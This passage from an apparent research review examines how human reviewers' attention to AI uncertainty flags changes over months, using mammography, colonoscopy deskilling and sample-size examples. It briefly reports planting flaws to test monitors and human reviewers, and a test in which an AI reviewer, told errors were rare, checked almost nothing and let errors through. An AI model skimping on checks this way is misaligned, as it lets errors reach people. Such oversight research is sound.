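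Approval of code written by people fell over roughly the same period in the same projects, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. They may have scrutinized AI code less, or the AI code may have improved. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which is evidence somewhat against improvement in the code, although each reviewer's experience also increases over time.

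The median reviewer contributed only 17 reviews, far fewer than the permission requests a Claude Code user can get in a day. Yu and colleagues also did not compare agents that expressed more doubt with those that expressed less, so their study can't show whether expressions of doubt would have slowed the change.

Other studies that follow users over time measure things less directly related to checking. *Generative Confidants* (2026) asked people to keep a diary for two weeks about their trust in AI for emotional support. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* surveyed 21, 36 and 23 participants in three waves over six months, but people left and joined between waves. Participants' confidence about checking difficult answers fell, but this may be partly because different people took part.

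MIT News describes an experiment in which people used chatbots to judge the news. A fifth of them gradually moved from relying on themselves to passively accepting the AI's guidance. One participant recalled the chatbots' emphasis on checking several sources, but said they had taught little about exploring the context of the images. The advice to check may have helped some people, but it did not stop others from becoming more passive.

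## How can lasting attention be told apart from other changes over months?

How often reviewers act on flags depends on how carefully they look, but also on how many flags mark a real error, how skilled the reviewers are and which of them have left. All of these can change within months.

Suppose reviewers change 70% of the flagged outputs that are wrong and 5% of those that are right. In the worked example, 34% of flagged outputs are wrong, so reviewers would change 27% of all flagged outputs. The table compares a month with these rates to two possible later months.

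| | Flags that mark a real error | Flagged errors caught | Flagged outputs changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 34% | 70% | 27% |
| Later, after an update fixes many errors | 20% | 70% | 18% |
| Later, after harder cases arrive | 60% | 42% | 27% |

After the update, the response rate falls by a third, although reviewers are as careful as before. After the harder cases arrive, reviewers miss almost twice the share of flagged errors that they did before, but the response rate does not change.

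### Changes in the signal

A cut-off that works well at one hospital in one year may produce far too many flags later. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, describe a trial run of Google's mammography system at 12 National Health Service (NHS) sites in London. The system ran silently from November 2023 to February 2024, so it did not influence the people reading the mammograms. It recommends recalling a woman for more tests when its suspicion of cancer passes a threshold. Although this suspicion is not an uncertainty signal, a confidence cut-off can drift in the same way.

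Kelly and colleagues set the thresholds using images from about 2016. After two weeks, the system recommended recall for 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. They wanted the system's recall rate to stay within two percentage points of the readers' rate, so they reset the thresholds. The system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, which met the target at only one service.

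The system still ranked images with cancer above images without it about as well as before, but the old thresholds no longer suited the new images. One cause was newer equipment. In the older images, the system had recalled 10.9% of women scanned with a newer model of machine, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor. Human readers had also become more selective since 2016.

If readers had seen these recommendations, they would probably have followed a smaller share of them than planned, and researchers studying response rates could have mistaken that for fatigue. The readers' own recall rate at the first service rose from 3.8% to 4.7% between the two parts of the trial. Chance could explain that rise, but researchers might have credited the system if the recommendations had been visible.

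An update can suddenly change a model's uncertainty signal. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for deciding whether an AI agent is reliable enough to deploy, and requires a new test after any material change to the agent, its tools or the kind of cases it handles. Monitoring of reviewers needs a similar rule, because comparing March with September means little if the model changed in June. No one seems to have published measurements of reviewers' attention before and after an update.

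### Did Polish doctors lose skill, attention or neither?

The best-known evidence that people's own performance changes comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the system switched on or off automatically depending on the date.

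Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The same 19 experienced doctors performed both sets. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding one were 31% lower.

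Every centre had AI over the same months, so any other change that winter could also have lowered the rate. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age, sex and symptoms don't capture. Budzyń and colleagues also acknowledge that rates fell most at the two centres where they were initially highest, which could be regression to the mean. They had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

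The results with AI add to the doubt. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% without AI in the first period. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of randomized trials in which AI raised detection by about eight percentage points. If only unaided performance had suffered, the rate with AI should have been well above 28.4%. Either AI helped much less than in those trials, or something lowered detection both with and without AI, such as a change in the patients.

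Even if AI caused the fall, the study can't show whether doctors lost skill or just looked less carefully. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title, suggest that when a tool reliably does a task, doctors practise it less and turn their attention to other parts of the job. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they meant their study to generate hypotheses.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and counted those in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

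| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval rules out a fall of more than about five points. The less experienced doctors' results are harder to interpret, because three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and the group had well over a year of practice between the first and last phases.

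The timing of AI use may explain why the two studies disagree. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect, if real, may wear off once doctors stop using AI. That would fit a lapse in attention better than a loss of skill, since a doctor who had lost the skill would need time to relearn it.

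People can also become more skilled by using AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on measures of quality, though it studied only six doctors. If reviewers catch more errors because they have become more skilled, a gradual loss of attention could go unnoticed.

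### Changes in who is reviewing

Staff turnover can hide a decline in every individual. Suppose ten reviewers each catch 80% of errors at first and 60% after six months. If five of them leave and are replaced by newcomers who catch 80%, the department's average is 70%, which hides half of the decline. Newcomers also show how people respond to the current signal before they get used to it. Comparing them with longer-serving colleagues gives an estimate of Wang and Baiocchi's habituation effect, provided that the two groups are otherwise similar.

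No one seems to have measured how turnover affects responses to uncertainty signals. The closest work is a theoretical paper, Gan and Gan's *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), which models an organisation's ability to find errors as shrinking without practice and recovering through training only after a delay. If the organisation loses a tenth of this ability each period and new training takes four periods to work, it has to start with about 37% more than it needs. Staff departures would reduce the ability in the same way.

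Dropout can also hide a decline, because the people who dislike a tool most tend to leave. Some of the 17 gig drivers who did not finish their week may have left for this reason. A study should therefore follow the same people over time and compare how those who left and those who stayed behaved early on.

### Measuring attention more directly

The most direct measure of lasting attention is the share of known model errors that reviewers correct, calculated separately for each month and confidence band. Reviewers may stay careful with low-confidence outputs but stop reading high-confidence ones, and an average over all outputs would also change whenever the proportion of outputs in each band changed.

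Unflagged cases need a separate check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies randomly sample AI-generated work and record which defects are found, how long it takes to find them, and whether and how a person had reviewed each item. A hospital could do the same with unflagged scans. In the worked example, 4% of unflagged outputs are wrong, so an independent check of 100 of them would find about four errors, and the records would show how many the original reviewers had caught.

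A group that works without visible signals, as in Penda's shadow mode, shows which changes affect everyone. Suppose the catch rate falls from 80% to 70% among reviewers who see the signals and from 60% to 58% among those who don't. Harder cases or a busy season could account for about two points of the ten-point fall, but the benefit of the signals has still shrunk from 20 points to 12.

These should be different people, because the Polish results raise the possibility that using AI on some days changes how a doctor works on others. Hiding the signals from regular users on a few cases instead tests how well they can still do the job unaided. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately. In one of Gan and Gan's simulations, the organisation with the best automated checker detected 99.3% of errors while the checker worked but only 21.5% when it first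 failed, because staff no longer practised.

Finally, a log should record separately whether a reviewer opened a flag, acknowledged it, changed the output and changed it correctly. At Penda, for example, clinicians followed most red alerts at least in part, but physicians judged most of their decisions unjustified. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws in the work of AI agents and measuring what share gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. That share measures the safety of the whole process. To measure reviewers' attention, a company would also have to record which flaws the monitors passed on to reviewers, since they can't respond to a flag they never received.

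### How many errors does a comparison need?

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether the catch rate has fallen from 80% to 70%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of model errors it needs in each period:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.16 + 0.21)}{0.01} \approx 290$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two catch rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. If the model is wrong in 2% of cases, 290 errors would occur in about 14,500 reviewed cases. A reviewer who handles 50 cases a day would need 290 working days, and a team of 15 would need about a month.

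Detecting a fall half that size, from 80% to 75%, takes almost four times as many errors, about 1,090 per period. Separate results for three confidence bands would need 290 errors in each band. The formula treats every error as independent, so more errors are needed if some reviewers lose attention and others don't. For comparison, Kelly and colleagues estimate that it takes 10,000 to 15,000 mammograms to measure an AI system's sensitivity to within five points for one group of women.

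Someone also has to find out which of the 14,500 outputs were wrong. Seeding, or planting known errors among the ordinary cases, removes that task because only the planted errors count. It reduces the number of cases needed only if the planted errors are more common than the natural ones.

| Share of cases with a planted error | Cases needed for 290 planted errors | Errors reviewers meet, planted and natural |
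|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29,000 | 3% |
| 2% | 14,500 | 4% |
| 5% | 5,800 | 7% |
| 10% | 2,900 | 12% |

At a seeding rate of 5%, the hospital needs 5,800 cases to get an answer, but reviewers see more than three times as many errors as before. People miss more errors when errors are rare (the low-prevalence effect), so the test would probably overstate how many errors reviewers catch on an ordinary day. Evans and colleagues avoided this by adding cancers slowly, which left them with only 50 after nine months.

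Realistic errors take work to make. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in research papers to test AI reviewers. The first errors were so basic that the models found them all, and making better ones required deleting information, such as the sentence that explained how the main outcome was calculated. In a hospital, each planted error would also need a believable confidence score, and someone would have to remove the error before it could affect a patient. Even a well-made set would test only whether people catch the kinds of error it contains.

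### Plans that assume reviewers stay the same

Organisations that deploy AI often need a figure for how well people will handle the cases it refers to them. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI agents on 750 questions about patients' records. In their plans, the system accepts an agent's answer if its stated confidence is above a threshold and otherwise sends the case to a person. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

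$$R = c\,a + (1 - c)\,a_h$$

where $c$ is the share of answers accepted without review, $a$ is the share of those that are right, and $a_h$ is the share of reviewed cases that people resolve correctly. Chatrath and colleagues measured $c$ and $a$ but had no human reviewers, so they assumed that $a_h$ was 90%. They say plainly that the results depend on this assumption, and they calculate the lowest value at which each plan would still meet its target of 76% reliability with 95% confidence.

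| Agent's model | Cases sent to a person | Estimated reliability | Lowest human success rate that meets the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21.3% | 84.3% | 66.1% |
| Sonnet 5 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 41.6% | 79.6% | 89.0% |

If tired or complacent reviewers resolved 80% of cases instead of 90%, three of the 15 plans that met the target would fail it, including those for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6-Luna. The plan for GPT-5.6-Luna has a margin of only one point. By the formula above, detecting a fall from 90% to 89% would take about 14,700 reviewed cases with known answers in each period, so a hospital could drop below its target long before it had enough data to detect the change.

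A hospital can still use the lowest acceptable rate to work out how large a decline it must be able to detect. If it measures a decline, it can recalculate the plan with the new rate without rerunning the agent.

### Less checking is not always worse checking

Review times are easier to log than catch rates, but a fall in them is ambiguous too. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks AI drafts and chooses how long to spend on each. In Lijo's main example, it takes five minutes on average to find an error that is there and ten to repair it, while an error that gets through costs 600 minutes later. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Above that level, the best time to spend is

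$$V = 5 \ln\!\left(\frac{q}{0.0085}\right) \text{ minutes}$$

where $q$ is the share of drafts with an error. Suppose a worker learns that $q$ has fallen from 20% to 2%. The best checking time drops from about 16 minutes to 4, and the catch rate from 96% to 58%. But the number of errors that get through stays at 8.5 per 1,000 drafts, because there are fewer to miss.

Now suppose the worker wrongly believes that the drafts have improved. Checking time and the catch rate fall just as much, but 85 errors per 1,000 drafts get through. So even a perfectly measured fall in the catch rate doesn't prove that reliance has become less appropriate. A hospital also has to know how often the model is wrong and how many errors reach patients.

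In this model, overestimating the AI's reliability tenfold saves about 12 minutes per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. Underestimating it tenfold loses only 7 minutes. Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers, not people. When 30% of drafts contained a wrong figure but the reviewer had been told 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 drafts and let errors through in 22.5% of the 40, compared with none when it knew the true rate. It corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so the missed errors came entirely from checking less. People may behave differently, but the result is a reason to record what reviewers open as well as what they decide.

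Lijo also calculates how much evidence would justify ending the checks. If $k$ independently checked drafts are all free of errors, the error rate is below roughly $3/k$ with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 0.85% takes 352 clean drafts in a row. If 4% of unflagged outputs were wrong, as in the worked example, the chance of passing this test would be less than one in a million. A model that passed would need retesting after a major update or a change in the kind of cases it handles.
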